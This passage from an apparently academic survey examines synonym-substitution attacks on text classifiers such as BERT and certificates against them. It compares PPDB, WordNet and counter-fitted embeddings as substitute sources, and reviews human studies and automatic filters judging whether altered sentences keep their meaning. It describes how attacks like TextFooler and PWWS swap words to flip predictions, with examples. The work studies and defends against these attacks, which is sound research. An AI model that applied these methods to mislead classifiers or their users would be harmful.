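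Chiang and Lee's first recommendation for better attacks is to identify a word's sense before replacing it. A certificate could use the same step, which would shrink the substitution set for "recommend" to "recommend" and "commend". The guarantee would then depend on the program that assigns senses. If that program chose "push for something", the certificate would cover "urge" and "advocate" and leave out "commend", the one good synonym. Even with the correct sense, a synonym may not combine naturally with the words around it, as Chiang and Lee acknowledge.

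### Synonyms found by translation

*PPDB* (Ganitkevitch, Van Durme and Callison-Burch, 2013) uses translators' work as evidence of paraphrase. It starts from English texts aligned with their translations and pairs any two English phrases that share a translation. For example, it pairs "thrown into jail" with "imprisoned" because both are aligned with the German word "festgenommen". This method is called pivoting, and the shared foreign phrase is the pivot.

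To score a pair, the method adds up the evidence from every pivot $f$ that the English phrases $e_1$ and $e_2$ share:

$$p(e_2 \mid e_1) \approx \sum_f p(e_2 \mid f)\, p(f \mid e_1)$$

This is the chance of ending at $e_2$ if one translates $e_1$ into a foreign language and then back, choosing each translation as often as the translators did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "thrown into jail" becomes "festgenommen" 50% of the time and a second German word 25% of the time. Suppose also that "festgenommen" comes back as "imprisoned" 20% of the time, and the second word does so 40% of the time. If no other translation leads to "imprisoned", the score is

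$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.2.$$

The score in the opposite direction is usually different, because "imprisoned" has its own set of translations. A good paraphrase can also have a low score. If a phrase has ten equally good paraphrases, their probabilities can add up to no more than 1, so their scores average at most 0.1.

The score measures how translators behave, which is related to sameness of meaning but less strict. The German word "festgenommen" ordinarily means "arrested", and people who are arrested do not always go to jail. Ganitkevitch and colleagues list "arrested", "detained", "incarcerated" and "locked up" among the paraphrases found for "thrown into jail", and mention a further group of incorrect ones.

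The Paraphrase Database draws on more than 106 million sentence pairs, with over 2 billion English words and text in 22 other languages, which it treats as one language. The sources include European Parliament proceedings, United Nations documents, newswire and film subtitles. Much of this is official or news prose, so its paraphrases may suit a news classifier better than a classifier of film reviews.

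Shared translations separate synonyms from opposites better than shared contexts do, because a translator who confuses "large" with "small" has made an error. Pavlick, Bos and colleagues (2015), in *Adding Semantics to Data-Driven Paraphrasing*, ranked phrase pairs by several kinds of similarity. Large/small and different/same were near the top of one ranking by shared contexts, while dad/father and female/woman were near the top of the ranking by shared translations.

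### Errors that come from the pivot

*PPDB 2.0* (Pavlick, Rastogi and colleagues, 2015) lists the ten highest-ranked paraphrases of "berries" in the first version of the database. "Embayments" is first, ahead of "strawberries", and "racks" is third. The likely cause is the French word "baie", which can mean a berry, a bay or an equipment rack.

WordNet's sense mismatches are synonyms in some sentences, as "urge" and "recommend" are, but "embayments" is never a synonym of "berries". The ambiguity is in the French word, so working out the sense of the English word would not help. Pavlick, Bos and colleagues attribute unrelated pairs to such ambiguity and to misalignment, where the program matches a phrase with the wrong part of the translation. They also note that pivoting often pairs a general word with a specific one, because translators vary how they refer to the same thing.

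The Paraphrase Database also pairs some opposites, including close/open, oppose/support and minimal/significant. If the synonym set included oppose/support, a certificate for "I support this film" would also cover "I oppose this film".

### How much of the database to use

PPDB comes in six sizes, from S to XXXL. Ganitkevitch and colleagues ranked the pairs by a hand-chosen combination of scores, and each larger size adds lower-ranked pairs. Size S has about 700,000 phrase pairs, and XXXL has more than 77 million. In samples that people labelled for Pavlick, Bos and colleagues, equivalence was the most common relation in S, but pairs in XXXL were most often unrelated. A paper that takes its synonyms from PPDB has therefore not fully specified its lists unless it gives the size.

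In version 2.0, Pavlick, Rastogi and colleagues replaced the hand-chosen ranking. They asked people to rate 26,455 pairs from 1 to 5, with five raters for each pair, and fitted a regression that predicts the average rating from 209 features. On held-out phrases, the new score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the human ratings, compared with 0.41 for the old ranking and 0.46 for similarity between word2vec embeddings.

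They then collected ratings for every paraphrase listed for 100 phrases from Wikipedia. The table below shows how many were good under three definitions of "good". The mean reciprocal rank scores each list by the position of its first good paraphrase (1 for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third) and averages the scores.

| Average rating that counts as good | Share of all ratings | Mean reciprocal rank, version 1.0 | Mean reciprocal rank, version 2.0 |
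|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 16% | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 4 or more | 4% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 4.5 or more | 1% | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The new ranking nearly always puts an acceptable paraphrase at or near the top, which is mostly enough for someone who needs only one. But five out of six entries in the full lists fall below even the loosest standard. A certificate covers every entry on its list, so it needs a cut-off, and these figures suggest a very high one.

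### Labels for the relation between two phrases

A ranking cannot distinguish a synonym from a more specific word. Version 2.0 therefore labels each pair of phrases as equivalent, entailing in one direction, mutually exclusive, related in some other way, or unrelated. The new top ten for "berries" begins with "strawberries", "raspberries", "blueberries" and "blackberries", all labelled as more specific. "Fruits" and "fruit" are labelled as more general, "grains" as related, and "beans", "seeds" and "kernels" as unrelated. The list no longer includes "embayments", but none of its ten words is labelled as equivalent. In natural language inference, swapping "berries" for "strawberries" could easily change the right answer.

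A classifier assigned these labels because the database is too large for people to label. Pavlick and colleagues trained it on pairs that five online workers had each judged, taking the majority label as correct. They tested it on phrases from SICK, a collection of sentences for research on entailment. Its labels matched the workers' on 79% of the pairs. They also matched on 70% of the pairs it labelled equivalent and 74% of those it labelled exclusive.

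Translations were especially useful for distinguishing equivalent pairs from the rest. A version of the classifier that used only contexts mislabelled 26% of the exclusive pairs as equivalent, while a version that used only translations did so for 6%. The translation version labelled slightly fewer exclusive pairs correctly, 30% compared with 37%. With all the evidence, the classifier labelled 73% of exclusive pairs correctly and 2% as equivalent, so most of the pairs it wrongly labelled equivalent were not opposites. Some were cases of entailment, such as cat/kitten. The workers' labels are an imperfect standard too, since the workers got 82% of the control questions right and agreed with each other only moderately.

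Mrkšić and colleagues took the synonym pairs for counter-fitting from these labels, so when the classifier wrongly labels two words equivalent, counter-fitting pulls their vectors together. The 70% precision may not hold for the single words they used, but the pairs were not checked by hand. PPDB 2.0 also takes some of the features for its quality scores and labels from WordNet. Because the three resources are not independent, agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

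### Phrases and word endings

Most of PPDB is no use to a certificate that covers only swaps of one word for another. The English part of version 1.0 has 221.4 million entries, but 52 million of them pair an expression with itself. Of the remaining 169.6 million, only 7.6 million (4.5%) are single words. Another 68.4 million are phrases, and 93.6 million are patterns with slots, such as one that turns "the X of the Ys" into "the Ys' X".

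PPDB's phrases include equivalents such as "last autumn" and "last fall", or "look at" and "watch", which WordNet does not list and embedding neighbourhoods are unlikely to supply. WordNet has some multiword entries, but it covered fewer than 1% of the phrases in SICK, compared with about 5% for PPDB. However, word-for-word substitution cannot replace "watch" with "look at", because that adds a word.

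Single-word certificates can still benefit from PPDB's inflected forms. Pivoting pairs two phrases only if they have the same grammatical label, and the labels for verbs include tense and person. So for "expect" in "few economists expect the data to show", PPDB lists "anticipate" in the matching form. It also lists "hypothesize", which is grammatical but means something else. The plural "berries" has its own entry, with mostly plural paraphrases. WordNet counts "berry" and "berries" once, which is one reason it covers about 155,000 words and PPDB about 1.6 million. The matching isn't perfect. For example, PPDB lists "play" as an equivalent of "is playing".

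### A certificate built on PPDB

Huang and colleagues took the synonyms for their certificates from PPDB. They used spaCy, a language-processing library, to filter the pairs by fine-grained part-of-speech tags. These tags distinguish "gives" from "give" as well as verbs from nouns. They don't specify a PPDB size tier in their description of the set-up.

One published swap changes a film "that hollywood too rarely provides" into one that it "too rarely gives". The verb keeps its ending and the meaning is close, though "gives" sounds unfinished without an object. The swap changed the classifier's answer from positive to negative. The filter checks grammar but not meaning, so "aloud" could replace "loudly" because both are adverbs.

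The resulting lists are short. The largest one-swap set here has 49 sentences, whereas seven words with eight substitutes each, the most that Jia and colleagues allow, would have 56 single swaps. Huang and colleagues trained their classifiers with up to three swaps per sentence and tested them with limits from one to six. A certificate with a limit of three guarantees nothing about a sentence with four synonyms replaced.

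The limit affects the geometry of the proof. A box around all the synonyms at every position would include sentences in which every word had changed. Huang and colleagues instead start with the smallest convex region that contains the original sentence and every sentence one swap away. For up to $\delta$ swaps, they stretch the region away from the original sentence $\mathbf{x}_0$, so that the corner for the one-swap sentence $\mathbf{p}^{(m)}$ moves to

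$$\mathbf{z}^{(m)} = \mathbf{x}_0 + \delta\,(\mathbf{p}^{(m)} - \mathbf{x}_0).$$

This is enough for two swaps. Suppose the swaps change the sentence's vectors by $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ respectively. The sentence with both swaps is then at $\mathbf{x}_0 + \mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2$, halfway between the corners $\mathbf{x}_0 + 2\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{x}_0 + 2\mathbf{d}_2$. A convex region that contains two points also contains their midpoint, so the proof covers that sentence.

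The drawback is a larger region. If a synonym is 0.5 away from the original word, its corner is 1.5 away when $\delta = 3$. Distant synonyms therefore loosen the bounds and can make the proof fail.

Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the classifier's input vectors from GloVe to counter-fitted ones, which place synonyms closer together. They could then verify up to 33.2% more sentences, and the gain was largest for a normally trained classifier with one swap allowed. Accuracy on unaltered sentences fell slightly.

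Jia and colleagues use counter-fitted vectors only to define the substitution sets. Moving two words closer together can add a swap to the list, and the certificate then has to cover more sentences. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, PPDB determines the list, so moving two words closer together makes the proof easier without changing which swaps are allowed.

In that experiment, PPDB supplies both the swaps and the synonym pairs that counter-fitting pulls together. This helps the proof most on pairs that appear in both sets, but it can also hide errors in PPDB. If PPDB wrongly treats two words as equivalent, the swap can enter the list, and counter-fitting can make the words' vectors so similar that the classifier hardly distinguishes them. The certificate then becomes easier to obtain for a swap it should not cover.

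### WordNet and embeddings together

CluCERT, a method for certifying large language models that Wang and colleagues published in December 2025, uses a pool of substitutes centred on WordNet, with nearest neighbours from an embedding and words from specialist lexicons added. They chose these sources partly for speed. CluCERT produces its altered copies about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, an earlier method that used a language model to fill in the replaced words.

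CluCERT uses a language model to rank the words of the input by importance and keeps only the top ones, so the certificate counts changes to a shortened text. It then makes 1,000 copies with words replaced at random positions. BERT compares each whole copy with the original, and CluCERT discards copies below a similarity threshold, which Wang and colleagues set separately for each task. It groups the remaining copies by meaning and counts votes only from the largest group.

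Wang and colleagues thus remove synonyms that don't fit by checking the whole sentence rather than by using WordNet's senses. Pooling the sources adds more good substitutes, but it also adds WordNet's synonyms for the wrong sense and loosely related words from embeddings. A certificate over a substitution set that included these bad substitutes would have to cover the sentences they produce. In CluCERT they affect only the vote, because the set its theorem covers does not depend on the pool.

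### The three resources compared

| | Counter-fitted embeddings | WordNet | PPDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of evidence** | Contexts in text, corrected with pairs from PPDB and WordNet | Lexicographers' judgement | Shared translations in 22 languages |
| **Word sense** | One vector for all senses | A synset for each sense, but most attack tools pool them | No separate senses, and ambiguous foreign words add errors |
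| **Inflection** | Other forms of the same word are often neighbours | Base forms only | Inflected forms have their own entries, usually matched by grammar |
| **Antonyms** | Pushed apart if listed as antonyms | Recorded separately from synonyms | Some present, and version 2.0 labels most of them |
| **Multiword phrases** | None in the word lists | Some, which TextAttack discards | 68.4 million pairs, which one-word swaps cannot use |
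| **Words with no entry** | 24,389 of 50,000 words have no neighbours in the lists of Jia and colleagues | Anything outside about 155,000 words, including most pronouns and prepositions | Anything outside about 1.6 million words |
| **Published example** | "expensive": costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford | "recommend": commend; in another sense, urge, advocate | "berries": strawberries, raspberries, blueberries, blackberries, fruits |

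## Do human readers accept the substituted sentences?

The first certificates relied on one small set of human judgements. Alzantot and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers to read film reviews that their genetic attack (a search that recombines altered texts) had changed until a sentiment classifier mislabelled them. The volunteers labelled 100 altered reviews as positive or negative, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. They also rated how similar 100 altered reviews were to the originals, from 1 ("very similar") to 4 ("very different"), and the average rating was 2.23.

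The average rating is only just on the similar side of the scale's midpoint of 2.5, though Alzantot and colleagues concluded that readers see little difference. The label result is better evidence, and it may understate how many labels the substitutions preserved. The volunteers did not label the original reviews, so some of the 7.7% of mismatches may come from reviews that are hard to classify in any version.

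Jia and colleagues relied on this study and ran no human study of their own. Their certificates cover much more than the volunteers read. The attack could change at most 20% of the words in a review and changed 14.7% on average, while the certificates allow every word with a substitute to change at once. The volunteers also read only film reviews, but Jia and colleagues certified classifiers for natural language inference too, where substituting a word is more likely to change the correct label.

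### Asking about meaning directly

People may call two texts similar because they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, therefore asked about meaning instead of similarity. They showed paid online workers the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked them to rate the statement "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They used 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset, and ten workers judged each pair.

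Texts from the genetic attack averaged 2.70, and texts from TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". Morris and colleagues propose 4 as the minimum score for saying that an attack preserves meaning. They later reached about 4 by tightening TextFooler's similarity thresholds, but this removed most of the attack's successes. The workers often disagreed, and for a typical pair, only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

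Some substitutions plainly change the meaning of the sentence. "A riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Morris and colleagues chose that example to illustrate a violation, but they also print ten randomly selected attacks, which include similar failures. "Hardly memorable" became "just memorable", and "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals". The first swap turns criticism into praise and the second turns praise into criticism, so the original labels are probably no longer correct.

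Morris and colleagues checked grammar with LanguageTool, a rule-based checker, instead of human readers. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make, such as "can't compares". Across 3,115 examples, the rule that catches this kind of error flagged the originals 25 times and the altered versions 328 times.

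They also tested whether readers notice the alteration. Workers saw a mix of real film reviews and reviews altered by TextFooler, about 20 words long on average, and judged which were which. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They wrongly suspected 19% of the real reviews, and they identified 57% of the altered ones but took the other 43% for real.

### Rating one swap at a time

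Rating swaps individually shows how many are bad, which a rating for the whole text does not. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, collected such ratings for four attacks on BERT classifiers for news and for Yelp reviews of businesses. For each attack, workers rated 100 swaps as bare word pairs and another 100 with an eleven-word window of text around the highlighted change. They rated their agreement that the change preserves the meaning on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 is "somewhat agree".

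| Attack | Source of substitutes | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Share above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embeddings | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's guesses for the missing word | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | BERT's guesses for the missing word | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

Without context, the WordNet swaps score about as well as the swaps from counter-fitted embeddings. In context, their score drops by more than a point, as we would expect if many are synonyms for a different sense of the original word. BERT's predicted words score badly with or without context. A word can fit a gap without meaning the same as the word it replaces, as when "bad" replaces "good" in "the film was good".

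Most attacks change several words. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid if every one of its swaps is acceptable, and estimate the share of valid attacks as

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\,p^{\,i}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change exactly $i$ words, $p$ is the share of single swaps that readers accept, and $N$ is the largest number of swaps allowed. For TextFooler, with $p = 0.24$, the chance that all the swaps are acceptable is 24% for one swap, 5.8% for two, 1.4% for three and 0.3% for four. Suppose, with an invented mix, that 10% of attacks change one word, 20% change two, 20% change three and the other half change four. Then

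$$0.1 \times 0.24 + 0.2 \times 0.058 + 0.2 \times 0.014 + 0.5 \times 0.003 \approx 0.04.$$

With the real mix, Hauser and colleagues also find that about 4% of TextFooler's attacks preserve meaning, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. Their claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning comes from these figures.

### Is the compounding estimate too harsh?

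Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the acceptability of each swap is independent of the others. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but argue that the error makes their estimate generous. One of their reasons is that a reader who accepts each change separately may still reject a text that contains all of them. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Their other reason is that three of the four attacks (all except PWWS) choose the final swap to keep the sentence as similar as possible, so it tends to be milder than the earlier ones. For attacks with several swaps, this makes the estimate too high. If the chances for two swaps are 0.40 and 0.08, their product is 0.032, but squaring their average of 0.24 gives 0.058. For attacks with one swap, the estimate is probably too low, because the only swap is also the final one and so is probably better than average.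 One-swap attacks matter a lot here because they supply 0.024 of the 0.04 in the invented mix.

Good swaps may also cluster in certain texts, since some texts may contain many words with close synonyms and others few. In the extreme case, where each text has either only good swaps or only bad ones, 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid however many words they changed.

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, asked five fluent English speakers to rate how similar original and altered texts were in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4, and accepted pairs that averaged at least 2.5. On Yelp, the word-substitution attack TextFooler fooled the classifier on 90.5% of the texts, but on only 7.2% when the altered text also had to keep the original meaning. By that standard, 8% of its successes were valid. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film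 reviews, the success rate fell from 96.4% to 41.5%, so 43% were valid.

Clustering alone cannot explain the 43%, because even perfect clustering gives only 24%. Part of the difference probably comes from the standard readers applied. Herel and colleagues asked about "similar meaning", told readers to ignore grammatical problems and set the threshold at the middle of the scale. Hauser and colleagues highlighted one word and required "somewhat agree". TextFooler's swaps may also be better on short film reviews than on the texts Hauser and colleagues used.

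Compounding matters more for a certificate than for an attack, because an attack stops as soon as the classifier's prediction changes. The median IMDB review has $10^{31}$ allowed versions, roughly what 33 words with eight substitutes each would produce. A version drawn at random would change about 29 of those words. If readers accepted 95% of swaps, and the swaps were independent, the chance that all 29 were acceptable would be $0.95^{29}$, or 23%. At TextFooler's 24% acceptance rate, it would be about one in $10^{18}$. Even synonym lists good enough to reach 95% would therefore leave most allowed versions with at least one change of meaning. These figures do not apply to labels, because a review can keep its label after many such changes.

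### Labels survive more often than meanings

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about texts of up to 50 words from IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp, altered by nine attacks. Each person first labelled and assessed five altered texts, mixed with five unrelated originals. Each person later compared four other altered texts with their originals and said whether the change had added grammar errors and whether it preserved the meaning, answering the question about meaning with "no" (1), "somehow" (2), "almost" (3) or "yes" (4).

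Readers gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. The second figure is the baseline that Alzantot and colleagues lacked. Readers disagreed with the original label on about one in nine unaltered texts, so the alterations account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement on the altered texts.

| Attack | Source of substitutes | Kept the original label | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) | Said to gain grammar errors |
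|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | Counter-fitted embeddings | 84.2% | 2.67 | 34.5% |
| IGA | Counter-fitted embeddings | 87.5% | 2.58 | 47.0% |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embeddings | 85.9% | 2.47 | 50.5% |
| Kuleshov | Counter-fitted embeddings | 86.8% | 2.09 | 43.9% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 2.09 | 48.0% |
| BERT-Attack | Language model | 71.1% | 2.07 | 55.4% |
| PSO | HowNet, a lexical database | 63.5% | 1.99 | 39.1% |
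| BAE | Language model | 55.4% | 1.7 | 29.0% |
| CLARE | Language model | 55.4% | 1.7 | 16.4% |
| All nine | | 71.86% | 2.11 | 40.6% |

Only the four attacks that use counter-fitted embeddings had label scores that were not significantly below those of the originals. WordNet scored lower, at 74.8%. This is some evidence that counter-fitted lists are safer for sentiment, though the attacks also differ in how they search and filter.

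FGA matters most here because it is the attack from the certification paper by Jia and colleagues. Its label score of 84.2% is reassuring but comes from only 101 ratings. The 95% confidence interval is about 77% to 91%, so the test could easily have missed a real drop of several points. FGA also has the best meaning score of the nine attacks, but that score comes from 58 ratings and is still between "somehow" and "almost". Jia and colleagues aimed to preserve labels, and the ratings mostly suggest that they did so for short reviews with few changes. The ratings don't support the stronger claim, common in later papers, that the sentences covered by the certificate mean the same as the original.

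FGA and IGA could change at most 20% of the words, while Dyrmishi and colleagues included texts from the other seven attacks with up to 40% changed. Meaning scores fell as more words changed, so the 20% cap probably explains part of their lead on meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no such relationship for labels, at least up to 40%.

Attacks that added few grammatical errors did not always preserve meaning. CLARE added the fewest errors but tied with BAE for the worst scores on meaning and on labels, where both were barely above the 50% that guessing would give. LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of the altered texts, while readers comparing the original and altered versions said that 40.6% had gained errors. If readers are right, the LanguageTool figures from Morris and colleagues may be too low.

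Readers also found the altered texts harder to understand, rating their clarity 2.60 out of 4, compared with 3.44 for the originals. They suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. FGA had the lowest rate of the nine for altered texts, at 46.5%. These numbers matter less for a certificate than for an attacker spreading spam, because a clumsy sentence may still have a clear label, which a classifier should get right.

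Studies of other tasks are scarcer. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built a benchmark from attacks on five tasks, three of them forms of natural language inference. They state that around 90% of the generated examples either change the meaning or mislead human annotators. However, automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples before any human saw them, because they failed to fool other models or changed too many words. Of the rest, about 30% to 40% failed because fewer than four of five annotators agreed on a label, and another 20% to 30% because the agreed label differed from the original. Annotators thus rejected roughly half to two thirds of the examples they saw.

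Before the filtering, annotators of TextFooler's outputs agreed only weakly on all of these tasks. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, they scored 0.20 for sentiment, 0.24 and 0.32 for two of the inference tasks, and 0.05 for the third, which asks whether a sentence answers a question. A score of 0.05 makes it hard to say that an altered text has a correct label.

### Why the studies disagree

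The table below converts the average meaning and similarity ratings to a common scale, where 0% is the lowest possible answer and 100% is the highest. The conversion is rough because the answers were worded differently.

| Attack | Alzantot and colleagues | Morris and colleagues | Hauser and colleagues | Dyrmishi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 59% | 43% | | 56% (FGA) |
| TextFooler | | 57% | 41% | 49% |
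| PWWS | | | 28% | 36% |
| BERT-Attack | | | 26% | 36% |
| BAE | | | 14% | 23% |

Hauser et al. and Dyrmishi et al. rank the four attacks they both studied in the same order, with PWWS and BERT-Attack nearly tied, although one study showed readers single swaps and the other showed them whole texts. The studies agree more on which substitutes are worse than on how bad they are.

The wording of the question probably accounts for much of the difference in scores. The genetic attack scored 59% when readers were asked how similar the texts were, and 43% when they were asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. Hauser and colleagues argue that layout matters too. They expect readers to approve two long documents that differ by a few words, because most won't look for the changes. Their own scores, from highlighted changes in short fragments, are the lowest in each row. Neither team tried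 both wordings on the same texts, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

Morris and colleagues rated TextFooler above the genetic attack, while Dyrmishi and colleagues rated it below FGA. This may be because only the original genetic attack could replace the same word repeatedly. Dyrmishi and colleagues also put TextFooler at a disadvantage by sampling evenly across amounts of change up to 40%. In the experiment by Herel and colleagues, TextFooler changed only about 13% of the words on Rotten Tomatoes.

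After word substitution, longer reviews are more likely to keep their original label but less likely to keep their meaning. *LBA* (2026) compares five word-substitution attacks on BERT. Ten volunteers labelled altered versions of 50 reviews from each of two datasets. They gave the original label 63% to 70% of the time on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, which average 20 words, and 87% to 91% of the time on the longer IMDB reviews for four of the attacks. A long review usually states its opinion several times, so readers can still recognise it after a few bad swaps. But a long review also has more words for an attack to change, and each change may alter the meaning. This is consistent with Herel and colleagues' finding that meaning survived far less often in Yelp's long reviews than in Rotten Tomatoes reviews.

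The fifth attack, HLA, scored only 64% on IMDB. It replaced about 20% of the words, while the others replaced 4% to 14%. A long text may therefore keep its label only while most of its words stay the same, but a certificate that covers every combination of listed synonyms doesn't limit how many words change. This evidence is only suggestive, because HLA's substitutions may also be worse in other ways.

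### Can a language model replace the readers?

In the same 2026 comparison, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, also labelled the altered texts. On Rotten Tomatoes, it gave 61% to 66% of them the original label, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered reviews. On IMDB, it gave 89% to 92% of the altered texts the original label for four attacks, and 61% for HLA. These rates are close to the volunteers', although GPT-4o judged outputs from a more restricted version of the attacks. For sentiment labels, a language model seems to be a reasonable substitute for readers, and it could label far more sentences than volunteers.

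Quality ratings from language models need more care. *YESciEval* (2025), which tests these models as judges of scientific answers, found that a small one, Llama 8B, scored deliberately damaged answers too generously and sometimes used criteria it had not been given. Larger models may do better, but a judge with this bias will make synonym lists look better than they are.

Readers can accept text that a machine has rewritten. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), 349 people judged whether rewritten personal stories still followed realistically from a summary of the original. A language model's rewrites passed, while rewrites by people did worse than the originals, and the researchers dropped the 70 lowest-rated. This test is looser than asking whether the meaning is the same. But unlike word-for-word substitution, rewriting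 a whole statement lets a model adjust the surrounding words to fit a change.

### Attack outputs are not a random sample

Nearly all of these ratings are for sentences that changed a classifier's answer, and a classifier is more likely to change its answer when the correct label has changed. Suppose an allowed set has 1,000 sentences, and the correct label has changed for 100 of them. A fairly good classifier changes its answer on 80 of those 100, and mistakenly on 45 of the other 900. If an attack reports one of these 125 sentences at random, there is a 64% chance that its correct label has changed, even though this is true of only 10% of the allowed set.

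Improving the classifier makes the sample less representative. If the classifier makes only 9 mistakes on the 900 good sentences, 80 of the 89 possible outputs have a changed label. The share of invalid outputs has then risen from 64% to 90% with the same synonym lists. Validity rates from attacks on different classifiers are therefore not directly comparable as measures of the lists.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, come closest to measuring this effect. They used the counter-fitted lists of Jia and colleagues and made one swap per sentence. They chose a pair of listed synonyms that the classifier scored very differently as single words, then edited other words in the sentence until swapping the pair changed the classifier's answer. They called the result a vulnerable example. One review compared a film to a bad high school production of *Grease*. Once they replaced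 "grease" with "musicals", swapping "bad" for "unhealthy" changed the classifier's answer.

Online workers labelled the sentiment of 100 original sentences and the 100 vulnerable examples made from them, before and after the synonym swap. The sentiment stayed the same for 85% of the originals and 71% of the vulnerable examples. Both groups used the same word pairs, so the 14-point difference comes from the sentences. The search would produce such a difference by selecting sentences where the swap matters to the classifier, since the swap often matters to readers in those sentences too. The edits may also have made the sentiment less clear before any swap, though they lowered the naturalness score only from 3.87 to 3.63 out of 5.

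The 85% is probably the best available estimate of how often one swap from these lists preserves a sentiment label, although the tested pairs were not a random sample, because the classifier's scores determined which ones were chosen. Some of the other 15% will be noise, since a worker might label the same sentence differently on two occasions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the swaps leave the sentiment unchanged "for most examples". That is enough to make the lists useful for finding weaknesses in a classifier, but a certificate also covers the examples where a swap changes the sentiment.

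Rating only the sentences that attacks select can also make the allowed set look better than it is. Attacks usually try to change few words, and some prefer changes that keep the sentence similar to the original, while a random member of the allowed set may have most of its replaceable words changed. Readers have rarely been asked to rate such sentences. The true share of invalid sentences in an allowed set could therefore be higher or lower than the ratings suggest.

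An attack that succeeds using only listed words proves that the classifier has no certificate for that input. Ratings of successful attacks therefore provide little evidence about the inputs that count towards certified accuracy. A better study would take certified inputs, draw sentences at random from their allowed sets, and have readers label them alongside the originals. None of these studies did this. Even that design would usually miss rare failures. If one allowed sentence in a thousand no longer fit the original label, a random sample of 100 would contain no such sentence about 90% of the time, but the certificate would still cover every such sentence.

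## Can automatic filters remove the bad substitutes?

No one can read every sentence in a typical allowed set, so researchers use automatic filters to discard bad substitutes. Most of these filters were developed for attacks, which need to check only the sentences they try. A filter may test word or sentence similarity, grammar, part of speech, word sense, or the probability of the new wording.

### Filters on pairs of words

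The simplest filter sets a minimum cosine similarity between the vectors of the old word and the new one. Chiang and Lee tested this on counter-fitted vectors, using words that the TextFooler attack had replaced in AG News stories. They mixed the right-sense synonyms of each word with one kind of unsuitable word at a time, and measured how well a cosine threshold separated the synonyms from the unsuitable words.

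Their measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that the filter accepts, and the area combines the two over all thresholds. A perfect filter scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 if half the candidate words are right-sense synonyms.

| Right-sense synonyms mixed with | Area under the curve |
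|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random uncommon words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 0.627 |
| Inflected or derived forms | 0.433 |

The cosine excludes opposites very well, although this test again relies on WordNet's antonyms, which counter-fitting had already pushed apart. It detects wrong senses poorly because "urge" is as close to "recommend" in a film review as in travel advice. The score of 0.433 means that inflected forms tend to be closer to the original word than true synonyms are, so raising the threshold tends to remove the synonyms first.

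A part-of-speech filter rejects a substitute whose part of speech differs from the original word's, such as an adjective replacing a verb. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) gives the example of "like", which a synonym dictionary may pair with "similar", but the swap fails where "like" is a verb. The filter can't catch a substitute with the right part of speech but the wrong meaning, such as "toughest" for "worst". TextFooler's version also lets nouns and verbs replace each other, so it would not have stopped the noun "bailiwick" from replacing the verb "study" in the headline about peptides.

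A word-sense filter, which Chiang and Lee recommend but don't test, would keep only the WordNet synonyms for the sense used in the sentence. They found that, on average, only 0.22 of a word's 30 embedding neighbours were synonyms for the sense used, which suggests that the filter would leave at least 78% of the words they examined with no substitute. A certificate built on the filtered lists would therefore cover few sentences, whether good or bad.

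### Filters on the sentence

A sentence encoder turns a passage into a single vector, and the filter rejects a swap if the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after it falls below a threshold. Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words per news item, using one kind of substitute at a time, and measured the similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which many attacks use. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did, and it made no difference whether the synonyms had the right sense. Even with random common words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above. Attacks often set their threshold at around 0.85 or lower.

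Chiang and Lee's explanation is that most encoders never learn to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words. Two encoders fine-tuned on a sentence-similarity benchmark were better at separating antonyms from synonyms, but one of them, a version of DistilBERT, still did not separate right senses from wrong ones very well. A larger general-purpose encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, did not work as a filter, so training data may matter more here than model size.

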